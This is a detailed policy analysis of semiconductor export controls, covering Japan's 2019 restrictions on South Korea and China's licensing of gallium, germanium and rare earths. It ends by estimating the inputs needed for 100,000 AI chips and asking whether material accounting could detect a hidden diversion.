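Japan's trade minister announced the first licence on 8 August 2019. He said METI doesn't usually disclose such decisions, but South Korea was "unfairly criticizing" Japan for an export ban (Xinhua's *Japan allows 1st export of chemical to S Korea* (2019)). That licence was for photoresist. The first for hydrogen fluoride gas came three weeks later, according to *Japan OKs 1st shipment of hydrogen fluoride to S. Korea* (Kim, 2019). Haggard and Kim report that Japan did not license liquid hydrogen fluoride until mid-November.

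The import figures below are from economist Younghoon Kim's *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (2024). They show the value of South Korea's imports from Japan, indexed so that the average for January 2018 to June 2019 is 100.

| | Hydrogen fluoride | Photoresist | Fluorinated polyimide |
|---|---|---|---|
| First licence | 29 August (gas), mid-November (liquid) | 8 August | September |
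| Imports from Japan, July 2019 | 17 | 192 | 109 |
| Imports from Japan, July 2019 to December 2020 | 12 | 110 | 83 |
| Japan's share of imports, before and after | 43% → 11% | 94% → 94% | 45% → 40% |

Photoresist buyers stocked up in July. Their imports then fell by two-thirds from that peak and stayed low for about six months before recovering. By then METI had eased the rules, allowing three-year bulk licences for some photoresist from 20 December.

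Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea nearly stopped. They fell 83.7 per cent, from about 2,940 tonnes in June to 479 tonnes in July (The Japan Times, 2019). December's exports were 794 tonnes, 838 times November's (Kwon, *Japan's Exports of Hydrogen Fluoride to Korea Soared 838 Times*), so Japan exported less than one tonne in November.

Researchers disagree about whether Japan withheld anything. Kim writes that Japan applied no restrictions in practice and that buyers reacted to the threat of them. Haggard and Kim say that Japan "effectively blocked" liquid hydrogen fluoride for more than four months. The tonnage supports Haggard and Kim, because shipments jumped as soon as licences came through, which would be odd if Korean buyers had lost interest. Kwon reports in *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports* that one producer, Morita Chemical, got its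 licence on 24 December and shipped on 8 January.

Kim's own figures also leave room for delays. His model of a Korean chipmaker assumes that the new paperwork raised the cost of buying hydrogen fluoride from Japan by 20 per cent, an estimate borrowed from the effects of an earlier trade agreement with the United States. It also assumes that each 1 per cent rise in relative cost reduces purchases from Japan, relative to other suppliers, by about 5.1 per cent. The ratio of Japanese to other imports would then fall to

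1.2^(−5.12) ≈ 0.39

of its old level, which would take Japan's share from 43 per cent to about 23. It fell to 11. Slow licensing probably explains much of the rest, along with buyers' doubts about Japan as a supplier.

### What the trade studies found

The most thorough analysis is Makioka and Zhang's *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, published in the *Journal of the Japanese and International Economies* in 2024. The estimates below come from drafts of the paper. Makioka and Zhang compared Japanese exports of each restricted material to South Korea with Japanese exports of the same material to other countries and of related products to South Korea. If a worldwide slump or a general fall in trade between the two countries had caused the drop, the comparison flows should have fallen too.

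Makioka and Zhang estimate that the controls cut the value of Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 96.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2019, when the fall was largest. To test whether chance could explain this, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time as if Japan had restricted some other product or destination. Very few of the repetitions showed a comparable fall. In a 2023 draft with a broader comparison group, they put the average fall from July 2019 to May 2021 at 87.9 per cent.

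The method could exaggerate the loss if the restrictions also affected the comparison group. For example, Japanese producers sent more hydrogen fluoride to the United States after losing Korean sales. The result hardly changed when Makioka and Zhang left out Japan's other main customers, so the bias is probably small.

They found no clear effect on photoresist or polyimide, but this is much weaker evidence, because customs categories are far broader than the grades Japan restricted. EUV and other restricted resists made up less than 1 per cent of their category by weight. They could have made up as much as about a quarter of its value, because EUV resist costs about $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram, while South Korea paid an average of $150 a kilogram for Japanese photoresist in 2018. A complete halt might have shown up in the total, but stockpiling could easily have hidden a delay of a few weeks.

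The polyimide figures are even less reliable. Japan's share of South Korea's imports was 21 per cent according to Makioka and Zhang, 45 per cent according to Kim, and 94 per cent according to Lee's 2025 University of Hawai‘i dissertation, *Three Essays on Innovation*. Each used a different customs code, and none covers only the restricted product.

### Why hydrogen fluoride and EUV resist diverged

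Hydrogen fluoride faced stricter scrutiny because it is on control lists for chemical weapons. Korean buyers also had an alternative supplier in China. Before the dispute, they already bought more hydrogen fluoride from China than from Japan, although much of the Chinese product was probably less pure.

Only the Japanese companies Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu made EUV resist in 2019, the Taipei Times reported, and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo said that a new resist takes up to two years to develop. The lack of suppliers elsewhere also explains the stockpiling in Kim's model, because a buyer who fears a cut-off can do little except buy early when nearly everything comes from one country. Kim uses the number of news articles about the dispute to estimate how likely buyers thought a refusal was, and his estimate peaks at 45 per cent in early August.

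Samsung found a way round the licences within weeks. By mid-August it had arranged to buy six to ten months' worth of resist from a Belgian plant run as a joint venture by JSR and the research institute imec. Makioka and Zhang estimate that South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose to about ten times their expected value that quarter. Most of the increase came from a higher price per kilogram, which suggests a switch to EUV grades.

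Makioka and Zhang call Samsung's purchases of photoresist from Belgium a successful substitution. Kim disagrees, because the supplier was Japanese-owned and Japan's photoresist exports to Belgium rose at the same time. Samsung did get photoresist without waiting for a licence to export it from Japan to South Korea, but it still depended on a Japanese company.

That dependence continues, because Japanese companies still make the great majority of EUV resist, some of it in plants abroad. Trade figures cannot confirm this, partly because a shipment's country of origin does not show who owns the plant.

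Hydrogen fluoride has a clearer customs record. Lee gives South Korea's average monthly imports up to June 2024, in millions of dollars:

| Source | July 2018 – June 2019 | July 2019 – June 2020 | July 2023 – June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 5.7 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| China | 6.4 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Taiwan | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| All countries | 13.2 | 6.2 | 5.5 |

After the dispute ended, South Korea's imports from Japan recovered to 38 per cent of their level in the last year before it. Imports from China fell by the same 62 per cent, so the drop does not by itself show a lasting loss of trust in Japan. Japan's share of imports, at 39 per cent, is close to the 43 per cent it held before the dispute. South Korea now imports less from nearly every country, as one would expect if its own producers had expanded, though lower prices or weaker demand may also have contributed. Imports were also unusually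 high in the year before the dispute. Compared with 2016–17, imports from Japan are down by only 30 per cent.

### South Korea's programme to make its own materials

In August 2019 the South Korean government named 100 strategic products and promised 7.8 trillion won (about $6.5 billion at the time) over seven years to help companies make them domestically. A year later it extended the list to 338 products.

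The chemical company Soulbrain produced the best-known result. In January 2020 the South Korean government announced that Soulbrain could mass-produce hydrogen fluoride pure enough for chips. Haggard and Kim give its purity as twelve nines, or one part impurity per trillion. In September 2020, 14 months after the restrictions began, Samsung said it had started using Korean hydrogen fluoride in part of its production.

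This was quick partly because Soulbrain was already building a plant when the dispute started, and the government only had to speed up the paperwork. South Korea's neon plant had the same advantage in 2022. A country starting without a plant or an experienced producer would need longer.

South Korean companies were slower to reach the most advanced grades of the other two materials. By 2021 Dongjin Semichem had developed a resist for ArF rather than EUV light, and Kolon Industries could make fluorinated polyimide, according to Jang in *Japan Accelerates Semiconductor Process Market Share... Domestic Technology Still 'Scarce'*.

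It is unclear how much the subsidies helped. In *Firm Responses to Export Controls*, Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026) studied listed Korean companies and found that those able to make the restricted materials expanded their plants and sales but did not increase research spending. They also found no evidence that the subsidies increased research spending. But Lee compared 17 likely beneficiaries with 214 other chemical companies and reports that research spending did rise. In both studies, these producers gained from the dispute. Soulbrain's quick success fits the view that companies mostly scaled up what they already knew how to do.

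### Chip output and losses in Japan

None of these studies identifies a fab that stopped for lack of materials. A year after the restrictions began, Asia Economy ran the headline *No Major Damage Reported... Ultimately, Both Countries Lose the Game*. The volume of South Korea's chip exports fell at the end of 2019, but demand for memory was already weak, and Makioka and Zhang do not consider their estimate conclusive. Haggard and Kim found no statistically significant change in the chip sector's profitability between the third quarters of 2018 and 2019.

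The restrictions did impose costs. Lee estimates that production costs at companies using the materials rose by 23 per cent compared with similar companies. That seems high for chemicals that make up a small part of a chipmaker's spending. However, the companies using the materials also include battery makers, which may have been growing for other reasons, and Lee measures total production cost, which rises with output.

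Japanese suppliers lost business too. Shares in Stella Chemifa, which makes hydrogen fluoride, fell by 16 per cent between 1 July and 7 August 2019, although Haggard and Kim do not compare this with the wider market. Combined sales at four Japanese producers that Makioka and Zhang examined fell by 2 to 3 per cent a year until 2020 and by 10 per cent in 2021, but average annual sales at their South Korean subsidiaries were 56 per cent higher in 2019–2021 than in 2016–2018. Some business therefore left Japan but stayed within the same corporate groups. These are before-and-after figures for a few companies, so other causes, including the pandemic, could explain part of the change.

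### Leverage and end-use information

Japan's strongest leverage came from EUV photoresist, but it used that leverage least, granting export licences for photoresist first and relaxing the rules within six months. It applied the most pressure through hydrogen fluoride, which South Korea proved able to make. The restrictions did not quickly settle the forced-labour dispute, and they gave Korean companies a reason to depend less on Japan.

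In principle, the licences worked better as a source of information. Each application gave METI the user's name and the product's grade, which is more than a bulk licence provides for each sale. But like a supplier's own sales records, an application would not show which chips the user made, and METI had no inspectors in Korean fabs to find out.

The licences also moved some trade outside METI's monitoring. Resist that Samsung bought in Belgium needed no Japanese licence for its final shipment, and hydrogen fluoride made in South Korea does not cross a border. Cooperation between the two governments may have been more useful. After consultations under World Trade Organization rules in October and November 2019, METI held a separate policy dialogue on export controls with South Korean officials on 16 December. It eased the photoresist rules four days later.

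A full embargo might have had very different effects. CISTEC's *On the Update to the Application of Export Controls* (2019) rejects the word "embargo" for what Japan did, which is fair for photoresist, since the first licence took only five weeks. South Korea's experience is therefore weak evidence of how long a fab could run without EUV resist. Its chipmakers also had willing suppliers in friendly countries, and Japanese companies wanted to keep them as customers. To cut Samsung off completely, Japan would also have had to stop JSR's joint venture from supplying it, which would probably have required Belgium's help.

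## China's export licences for gallium, germanium and other materials

China's licensing system for chip materials collects more information than Japan's did in 2019. Exporters must report what happened to the goods after delivery, and foreign buyers who refuse checks will find it harder to buy again. No existing system comes closer to monitoring chip inputs, although China has also used it as leverage against the United States.

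AI processors consist mainly of silicon, so gallium and germanium matter more for the equipment around them. Hart and Funaiole write in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* that data centres use gallium nitride in their power electronics. Germanium's largest use in the United States is in fibre optics, according to Tolcin's US Geological Survey summary, *Germanium* (2026).

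China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium in 2025, according to the Survey's companion summary, *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). That gives a concentration index of at least 9,801. Estimates for germanium vary more. *China's mineral export restrictions* (Wachtmeister, 2025), a study of Chinese customs records and prices, puts China's share of refining at 92 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *China strategically slows exports of critical materials used in semiconductor fabrication* cites 63 per cent of supply, which still gives an index of at least 3,969.

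### The measures since 2023

China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, announced on 3 July 2023 that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. The announcement came four months after the Netherlands and Japan joined American limits on chipmaking equipment. The requirement applies to exports to every country and covers the two metals and compounds such as gallium arsenide, in forms ranging from finished wafers to scrap.

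On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls again, MOFCOM banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers "in principle". It separately banned sales of all dual-use items to the US military. The order held "any organization or individual of any country or region" responsible for violations, according to CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths*, so a trader in a third country could not legally resell the metals to an American customer.

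On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced new tariffs, China also introduced export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. On 9 October it announced much broader rules that would also apply to goods made abroad.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan on 30 October 2025. The White House said that China would issue general licences amounting to the "de facto removal" of the controls it had imposed since 2023. MOFCOM promised less in its one-sentence notice, *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025), which suspended China's ban on mineral exports to the United States until 27 November 2026 but did not mention the 2023 licences.

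China extended the suspensions for two months shortly before they were due to end. It announced the extension for the October 2025 rare earth rules on 9 November 2026, a day before the rules were due to return (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026), and the extension for gallium, germanium and antimony on 24 November, three days before the deadline (王, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). Analysts quoted in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (Alaska Native News, 2026) said the new date roughly matched the timing of the trade truce.

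| Introduced | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium, all destinations | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on dual-use sales to US military users | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and related magnets | In force |
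| October 2025 | Wider rare earth rules, including for goods made abroad | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

American buyers can therefore apply for gallium again, but they still need a licence. MOFCOM has up to 45 working days to decide on an application, and the latest two-month extension contains only about 42, so an exporter who applied on the first day could still be waiting when the ban returned.

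### The rare earth rules for advanced chips and AI

The October 2025 rules are the only Chinese controls described here that single out advanced chips and AI. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) covers certain magnets, parts that contain them, and sputtering targets, the pieces of metal from which a tool knocks atoms onto a wafer. A company outside China would need a Chinese permit to export such an item if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value. A machine module worth $1 million would meet that threshold if it contained $1,000 of these rare earths.

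MOFCOM would normally refuse permits for military uses. It would decide case by case on items for logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, memory chips with at least 256 layers, the equipment and materials to make either, or AI research with potential military uses. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* notes that these thresholds are almost identical to those in American controls on China.

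The 14-nanometre and 256-layer thresholds do not precisely identify AI chips. The 14-nanometre limit also covers phone processors, and memory with 256 or more layers is flash storage, not the type stacked beside an AI processor. MOFCOM could not tell what a chip was for unless the applicant disclosed more than its technical generation.

Under the notice, each seller would also give the next recipient a declaration stating the percentage of the item's value that came from controlled rare earths and warning that exporting the item again required a permit. The recipient would then do the same for its own customers. This system closely resembles the chain of custody for chips described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

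Nobody knows how well the rules for foreign-made goods would work, because China suspended them before they were due to start on 1 December 2025. A toolmaker would have had to trace the rare earths in every small magnet it bought, and China's commerce ministry would have had to detect false declarations between companies that had no direct dealings with China.

### How a licence application works

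The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) sets out the current procedure for exporting dual-use goods. The exporter first checks whether its product is on the control list, and can ask MOFCOM if unsure. The foreign buyer cannot apply for the licence, even though much of the required information is about the buyer.

The exporter submits identity documents, the sales contract, a technical description or test report, and proof of who will use the goods and for what. Canada's Trade Commissioner Service's *Navigating China's export control license application* adds that the importer and end user must supply a statement that the use is non-military. MOFCOM may ask the buyer's own government to certify some of the documents. The end user must also promise not to change the use or pass the goods to anyone else without MOFCOM's permission.

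MOFCOM then decides, alone or with other departments. It has 45 working days, about nine weeks, from when it accepts the application, not counting time spent identifying the product, consulting experts, or visiting the exporter or end user. If MOFCOM thinks the sale could significantly affect national security, it refers the case to the State Council, China's cabinet, and sometimes also to the Central Military Commission. Those cases have no time limit. MOFCOM often misses the published deadlines, according to the Trade Commissioner Service's *Understanding China's Export Control Law*.

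An ordinary licence covers one export to one end user and lasts up to a year. A general licence can cover repeated exports to several users for up to three years, but the exporter needs an internal compliance system, a record of past exports and fairly stable customers. Customs will not release the goods without a licence.

After shipment, the exporter must report the goods' arrival, installation and use. MOFCOM can also check the end user. If the user doesn't cooperate and MOFCOM cannot verify the use, it may put the user on a watchlist. An exporter who wants to sell to that user must submit a risk assessment, and the 45-day limit no longer applies. MOFCOM can put a user that breaks the rules on a stricter control list, which may cut off its supply.

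These documents give Beijing a detailed view of foreign supply chains. Each application links a Chinese producer to a foreign company, a grade of material and a stated use. Thousands of applications could reveal which companies depend on Chinese gallium and which have no other supplier. Wachtmeister reports that observers noticed this possibility in 2023 and thought China might be preparing for stricter measures.

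MOFCOM has less information about products further down the supply chain. A company that turns gallium into wafers may count as the end user, even though it sells them to chipmakers around the world. The regulation requires a report on how the gallium was used, but that report might cover only the production of wafers. MOFCOM would also need information from the wafer maker's customers to trace the wafers into chips.

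### Prices and shipments

Buyers rushed to import before the first licence requirements took effect. Global Times reported that China exported 7.58 tonnes of gallium products in July 2023, almost five times as much as in June, and none in August. MOFCOM said on 21 September that it had approved some applications (Xinhua's *China approves certain export applications for gallium, germanium* (2023)). That was about seven weeks after the rules began, within the 45 working days the current regulation allows.

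The lasting effects varied by material. Wachtmeister compares average monthly exports before and after each control, leaving out the first few months of disruption. His data end in the autumn of 2025, before China suspended its ban on exports to the United States.

| Material | Change in China's exports | Peak price rise in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium, unwrought (raw metal) | −66% | 365% |
| Gallium, wrought (processed metal) | −4% | Not given |
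| Germanium, wrought | −60% | 400% |
| Antimony, unwrought | −94% | 437% |
| Dysprosium oxide, a rare earth | −29% | 289% |
| Rare earth magnets | +25% | Not given |

Prices inside China rose much less. In August 2025 germanium cost $2,041 a kilogram there and about $4,000 in Europe and the United States, according to Project Blue's *US and EU germanium prices surge as material remains scarce*. Controls like these therefore help Chinese companies that make products from the metals, whether or not that is the intention.

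The American suspension did not bring gallium prices down. Hart and Funaiole report a record of $1,850 a kilogram in April 2026, more than three times the price at the start of 2025. They also find that China's exports of unwrought gallium fell by 94 per cent in 2025 and had not recovered in 2026. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers, said it generally received permits for customers in Asia and Europe but had received none for the United States.

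China was still supplying gallium in 2025, mainly to buyers it had chosen to license. Argus Media counted 17,748 kg of gallium metal exports in the first half of the year, only 9 per cent less than in the same period of 2024 and nearly as much as the United States uses in a year. Almost three-quarters of the metal went to Japan. Hart and Funaiole's conclusion that little Chinese gallium was reaching global markets therefore goes too far for 2025. Their total probably differs from Argus Media's because Argus Media included wrought gallium, exports of which hardly fell.

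Germanium exports fell more steadily. Tolcin gives 36,656 kg for the first nine months of 2023, 18,787 kg for the same months of 2024 and 7,520 kg for those of 2025, a drop of 79 per cent in two years. The average European price rose from $1,392 a kilogram in 2023 to $4,100 in 2025.

### Antimony through Thailand, gallium as art supplies

According to Wachtmeister, direct exports of gallium and germanium to the United States stopped as soon as China began requiring licences in 2023, 16 months before the official ban. Yet Tolcin estimates that the United States imported 21,000 kg of germanium metal in 2024, almost the same as in 2023. Other producers may have increased their supply, but some Chinese metal probably arrived through third countries.

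The evidence for rerouting is stronger for antimony, which is used in batteries, chips and flame retardants. Between December 2024 and April 2025 the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, more than in almost the previous three years combined, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban* (2025). Neither country mines much antimony. Each has one smelter, and Mexico's was closed until April. Both became leading buyers of Chinese antimony in the same period.

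Much of the trade involved one corporate group. Thai Unipet, a subsidiary of the Chinese producer Youngsun Chemicals, shipped at least 3,366 tonnes of antimony products to the United States between December and May, about 27 times as much as a year earlier. The buyer was a Texas company that had previously bought most of its antimony trioxide from Youngsun Chemicals. The shipping records do not give the origin of the raw material, so they do not prove that anyone broke the ban.

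Levi Parker, who runs the American company Gallant Metals, described a cruder method for gallium. His agents in China bought about 200 kg a month, and a shipping company sent the metal through another Asian country with labels such as iron, zinc or art supplies. At that rate he would import 2,400 kg a year, an eighth of American consumption. A monthly shipment would take up about 34 litres, less than a large suitcase holds. American law doesn't forbid buying gallium, so only China had a reason to stop him.

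China started a campaign against smuggling in May 2025, with prison terms of more than five years in serious cases. Wachtmeister's figures show recorded exports of antimony oxides falling to almost nothing from that month. The campaign may have worked for declared shipments, but customs records cannot track antimony that smugglers declared as something else.

These cases show that MOFCOM's licensing records can be wrong or incomplete. If an exporter obtained a licence to sell to a Thai company that planned to resell the metal, the records would list the wrong end user. MOFCOM would have no record of gallium shipped as zinc.

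American statistics are little better. At the end of 2024, American gallium users held 3,410 kg in stock. The country imported an estimated 25,000 kg in 2025 and used 19,000 kg, and stocks at the end of the year were 3,400 kg. The same calculation that inspectors use for uranium gives

3,410 + 25,000 − 19,000 − 3,400 = 6,010 kg

or about a quarter of the year's imports. The missing gallium is probably nothing sinister. Some may be in traders' warehouses, some may have left the country (the Survey has no export figure), and companies may not have reported all their use. But a public account of gallium that leaves six tonnes unexplained could not detect the diversion of a few hundred kilograms.

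### New producers and the cost to chipmakers

The United States reduced its direct purchases of Chinese gallium much more than its dependence on Chinese production. Kumar argues in *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (2026) that the country proved resilient because it found gallium in Japan, Germany and Canada, and American gallium imports more than doubled in 2025. But Hart and Funaiole say that most of the main suppliers that year produce no primary gallium. They recycle chipmaking waste, which usually contains Chinese metal. Japan and Germany were also the main destinations for China's licensed exports.

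New primary production is possible because gallium is common in bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Schnebele lists projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. The Survey estimates that older plants outside China, mostly idle, could make another 100,000 kg a year, five times what the United States uses. In November 2025 the US government awarded $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana. Hart and Funaiole do not expect the new American-backed plants to reach full capacity before mid-2027. Investors also face the risk that China will resume exports and push prices down again, since cheap Chinese gallium drove out earlier competitors.

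The United States can get germanium from Canadian and Belgian refiners and from recycling. Its imports of the metal fell by two-thirds in 2025, to 7,000 kg, but its imports of germanium dioxide rose to 17,000 kg, and the combined total fell by a quarter. Tolcin attributes the rise in dioxide imports to buyers who feared new tariffs on Canadian goods, so the increase may not last.

Before the 2024 ban, the US Geological Survey modelled a complete cutoff of gallium and germanium from China. *China germanium and gallium ban could lead to $3.4B hole* reports that the cutoff would reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 per cent. Semiconductor device makers would bear more than 40 per cent of that loss, according to S&P Global.

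High prices alone should do chipmakers little harm. At the record price of $1,850 a kilogram, a year's American gallium consumption would cost $35 million, which is small compared with the value of the chips made from it. A company that can't buy gallium at all is worse off. Neo Performance Materials, the main North American supplier, said a shortage of scrap was limiting its growth despite strong demand. Neither Hart and Funaiole nor Schnebele reports that a chip factory stopped for lack of gallium.

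### Slow clearance for Taiwan and duties on a Japanese gas

In August 2026 Taiwanese optics, chipmaking equipment and aerospace companies reported long waits for Chinese germanium, quartz products and permanent magnets. Some lost orders while they waited, according to Nikkei reporting relayed by Tom's Hardware. China had controlled quartz exports since late 2024. The delayed quartz products probably did not include the purest sand for crucibles, because China imports most of that.

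Tom's Hardware interprets the delays as selective pressure. MOFCOM knows each buyer and intended use, so it could slow shipments to sensitive industries while letting others through, without announcing an embargo. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Tom's Hardware infers that China was targeting Taiwan partly because all of Nikkei's sources were Taiwanese, which could reflect whom Nikkei interviewed. Distinguishing targeting from general slowness would require comparing waiting times for similar companies in other places.

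Licences are not China's only tool, as its September 2026 deposits of up to 99.2 per cent on Japanese dichlorosilane show. Fabs combine this gas with ammonia to coat wafers with silicon nitride, an insulator:

3SiH₂Cl₂ + 4NH₃ → Si₃N₄ + 6HCl + 6H₂

At the highest rate, the deposit nearly doubles what a Chinese fab pays up front, giving the fab a strong reason to buy from a Chinese producer instead. Even if Japanese prices are unfairly low, as China says, the measure favours domestic producers and helps China rely less on Japan. It gives China no new information about chip production, because the deposit depends on the gas's origin, not its use.

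### Can the same licences serve as leverage and verification?

China says its controls protect national security and help prevent the spread of weapons. In answers reposted by SMM's *The scope of rare earth items subject to this round of controls*, MOFCOM called controls on dual-use rare earths a common international practice. These reasons have some substance. Military radar uses gallium, and one American THAAD missile-defence battery needs about 77 kg of it, according to Hart and Funaiole. The United States justifies its chip controls in much the same way.

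Critics point out that several Chinese controls came within days of American measures, and Wachtmeister concludes that the first controls were mainly meant to deter further technology restrictions. In August 2024 MOFCOM said its policy was not aimed at any country, although by then direct gallium exports to the United States and the Netherlands had been zero for a year. Japan remained a major customer even though it had also joined the American chip controls, so retaliation does not explain every decision.

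Hart and Funaiole suggest four reasons for the continued lack of licences to export gallium to the United States: a backlog, genuine military concerns, help for Chinese industry, and bargaining power. The recovery in rare earth magnet exports is evidence against a simple backlog. These exports fell by 73 per cent in May 2025 but recovered by July and August, after Chinese and American officials agreed in June to speed up licences. MOFCOM can evidently process applications quickly when the government wants it to, though it may still have put magnets ahead of gallium because many more factories depended on them.

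A verification system needs buyers to give accurate information, but they have a reason not to if China also uses the licences as leverage. An American gallium user that names its customers gives MOFCOM a list of companies that a future ban would hurt. If it expects a refusal anyway, it may prefer someone like Parker. The watchlist is officially for buyers whose use MOFCOM can't verify, but TIMEWELL's *China export control law system comprehensive guide* counts 40 Japanese entities added to it in February and June 2026, during a dispute between the Chinese and Japanese governments. Outsiders cannot tell whether those entities failed a check or were added because of the dispute.

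Other governments would also have to trust China's account of the results, because MOFCOM doesn't share its records with an independent body. American and Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment have the same problem. In the nuclear system, a buyer reports to the IAEA, which doesn't sell nuclear material or have the power to block sales.

An agreement on AI chips could still adopt the end-user certificates, installation reports and declarations passed from seller to buyer, and send copies to an international inspectorate. Suppliers would need to commit to approving any sale that met published conditions, so that buyers did not lose supplies for answering honestly.

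China would also have to accept checks on its own fabs. Its regulation forbids Chinese companies to accept foreign governments' inspections related to export controls without MOFCOM's consent, though it provides for cooperation under treaties. Violators face fines of up to 3 million yuan and, in the worst cases, a suspension of business. MOFCOM itself currently claims the right to check how foreign companies use Chinese materials.

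## Whether chip inputs could be measured and hidden plants found

Licence applications and end-use reports depend on buyers answering truthfully, so an inspector would want to check them against physical quantities. Uranium inspectors do this with a material balance. To see whether the same method would work for chips, suppose a country with declared fabs secretly makes 100,000 AI processors.

The largest training clusters of late 2024 had about 100,000 chips, according to *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024). Governments have not agreed on an equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity for AI chips, and some would want to detect far fewer. One of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 processors, which were introduced in 2022. A method that misses 100,000 chips could not meet that standard.

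### The inputs behind 100,000 AI chips

The H100 has a single processor die of 814 square millimetres, close to the maximum of about 858 that a lithography machine can print, according to Readly (2024). The research group Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 mm of a wafer is unusable, which leaves a disc 294 mm across. A standard approximation for the number of dies that fit is

π × 294² ÷ (4 × 814) − π × 294 ÷ √(2 × 814) ≈ 83 − 23 = 60

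where the subtraction removes dies cut off by the round edge. If 80 per cent of them work, the number of wafers needed is

100,000 ÷ (60 × 0.8) ≈ 2,100

Epoch AI puts yields for advanced dies at 50 to 85 per cent, with large dies near the low end, so 80 per cent is optimistic. Packaging ruins another 1 to 5 per cent. Together, these figures give 2,000 to 3,500 wafers. As a cross-check, Tom's Hardware's *Spitballing Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU die manufacturing costs* assumes 55 saleable dies per wafer for a large graphics chip, including some with defects, which would mean 1,800 wafers.

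The amount of EUV photoresist depends on how many layers the fab prints with EUV light. TSMC's 5-nanometre process, the family used for the H100, has up to 14 such layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology*. TrendForce's *Samsung's 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024) gives 20 for Samsung's 3-nanometre process, and SemiAnalysis gives about 25 for TSMC's first version. With 20 layers and 1.5 ml of resist per coat, the fab needs

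2,100 × 20 × 1.5 ml = 63 litres

The 1.5 ml is an assumption and is probably high. Li, Lehmann and Greene (2005) found that 0.4 to 0.5 ml was enough for thin resists and 0.9 to 1.0 ml for thicker ones. Using the lowest and highest values throughout gives a range of 11 to 130 litres.

Those 20 layers also take 42,000 exposures. ASML's main EUV machine is rated at 230 wafers an hour, so it would need about 180 hours. The range is 120 to 760 hours, with the slowest case assuming half the rated speed and 25 layers. A single machine could therefore do all the EUV printing in about five days to a month.

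The quartz estimate is the least certain. If a silicon crystal has 1 to 2 metres of usable length, and each wafer takes up about 1 mm including the saw cut, one crystal yields 1,000 to 2,000 wafers. A crucible for 300 mm wafers may last for only one crystal, so the job needs about two crucibles.

Newer AI chips need more material. NVIDIA's B200 has two dies of about 800 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI, so all of these amounts double.

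| Input | 100,000 one-die chips | Range | 100,000 two-die chips | One-die amount as a share of a year's world total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 2,100 | 2,000–3,500 | 4,200 | 0.05% of 3 and 5 nm wafers |
| EUV resist | 63 litres | 11–130 litres | 126 litres | 0.05%, if other fabs use as much per wafer |
| EUV machine time | 180 hours | 120–760 hours | 360 hours | Under 0.01% of the hours available on 314 machines |
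| Quartz crucibles | 2 | 1–4 | 4 | About 0.0002% of solar demand by weight, at 60 kg each |

The wafer share is based on Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 million wafers in 2025. At that rate, the world's fabs produce 2,100 wafers in about five hours.

Memory takes more silicon than the processors. A teardown in TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) found eight memory stacks in the package. The Next Platform expected each stack to be eight dies high, which would make 64 memory dies per chip. Epoch AI uses a footprint of 11 mm square for a stack. If each die is that size, about 500 fit on a wafer. At an assumed yield of 80 per cent, 100,000 chips with two processor dies each would need 16,000 memory wafers, nearly four times the number needed for their processors. Stacks twelve dies high would raise this to 24,000.

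### Which inputs would reveal the diversion

Estimates of world totals are too imprecise to reveal a diversion this small. Epoch AI's estimates of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2025 total 93,000 wafers more than SemiAnalysis's, a gap more than 40 times the size of the diversion. Both organisations work from outside the company, so inspectors with access to TSMC's own records could make much more accurate estimates.

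Take a fab that finishes 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year. The secret 2,100 wafers are 0.9 per cent of its output, and they account for about the same share of its resist, gases and machine time. On the same assumptions, the fab uses 7,200 litres of EUV resist a year. For a 95 per cent chance of noticing that 63 litres had gone to undeclared wafers, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the standard deviation of the measurement could be no more than

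63 ÷ 3.29 ≈ 19 litres

or 0.27 per cent of the total. Uranium enrichment plants can achieve that, but their operators weigh and analyse the uranium that leaves. Most of the resist runs off the spinning wafer. Chris Mack, of the measurement company Fractilia, estimated in Semiconductor Engineering's *Improving EUV Process Efficiency* that 70 to 90 per cent goes down the drain, and *Inkjet photoresist printing for semiconductor devices* gives 90 to 95 per cent. An inspector would have to work out how much the declared wafers should have used. If the fab overstated every coat by 0.013 ml, about a quarter of a drop, the missing 63 litres would disappear from the accounts.

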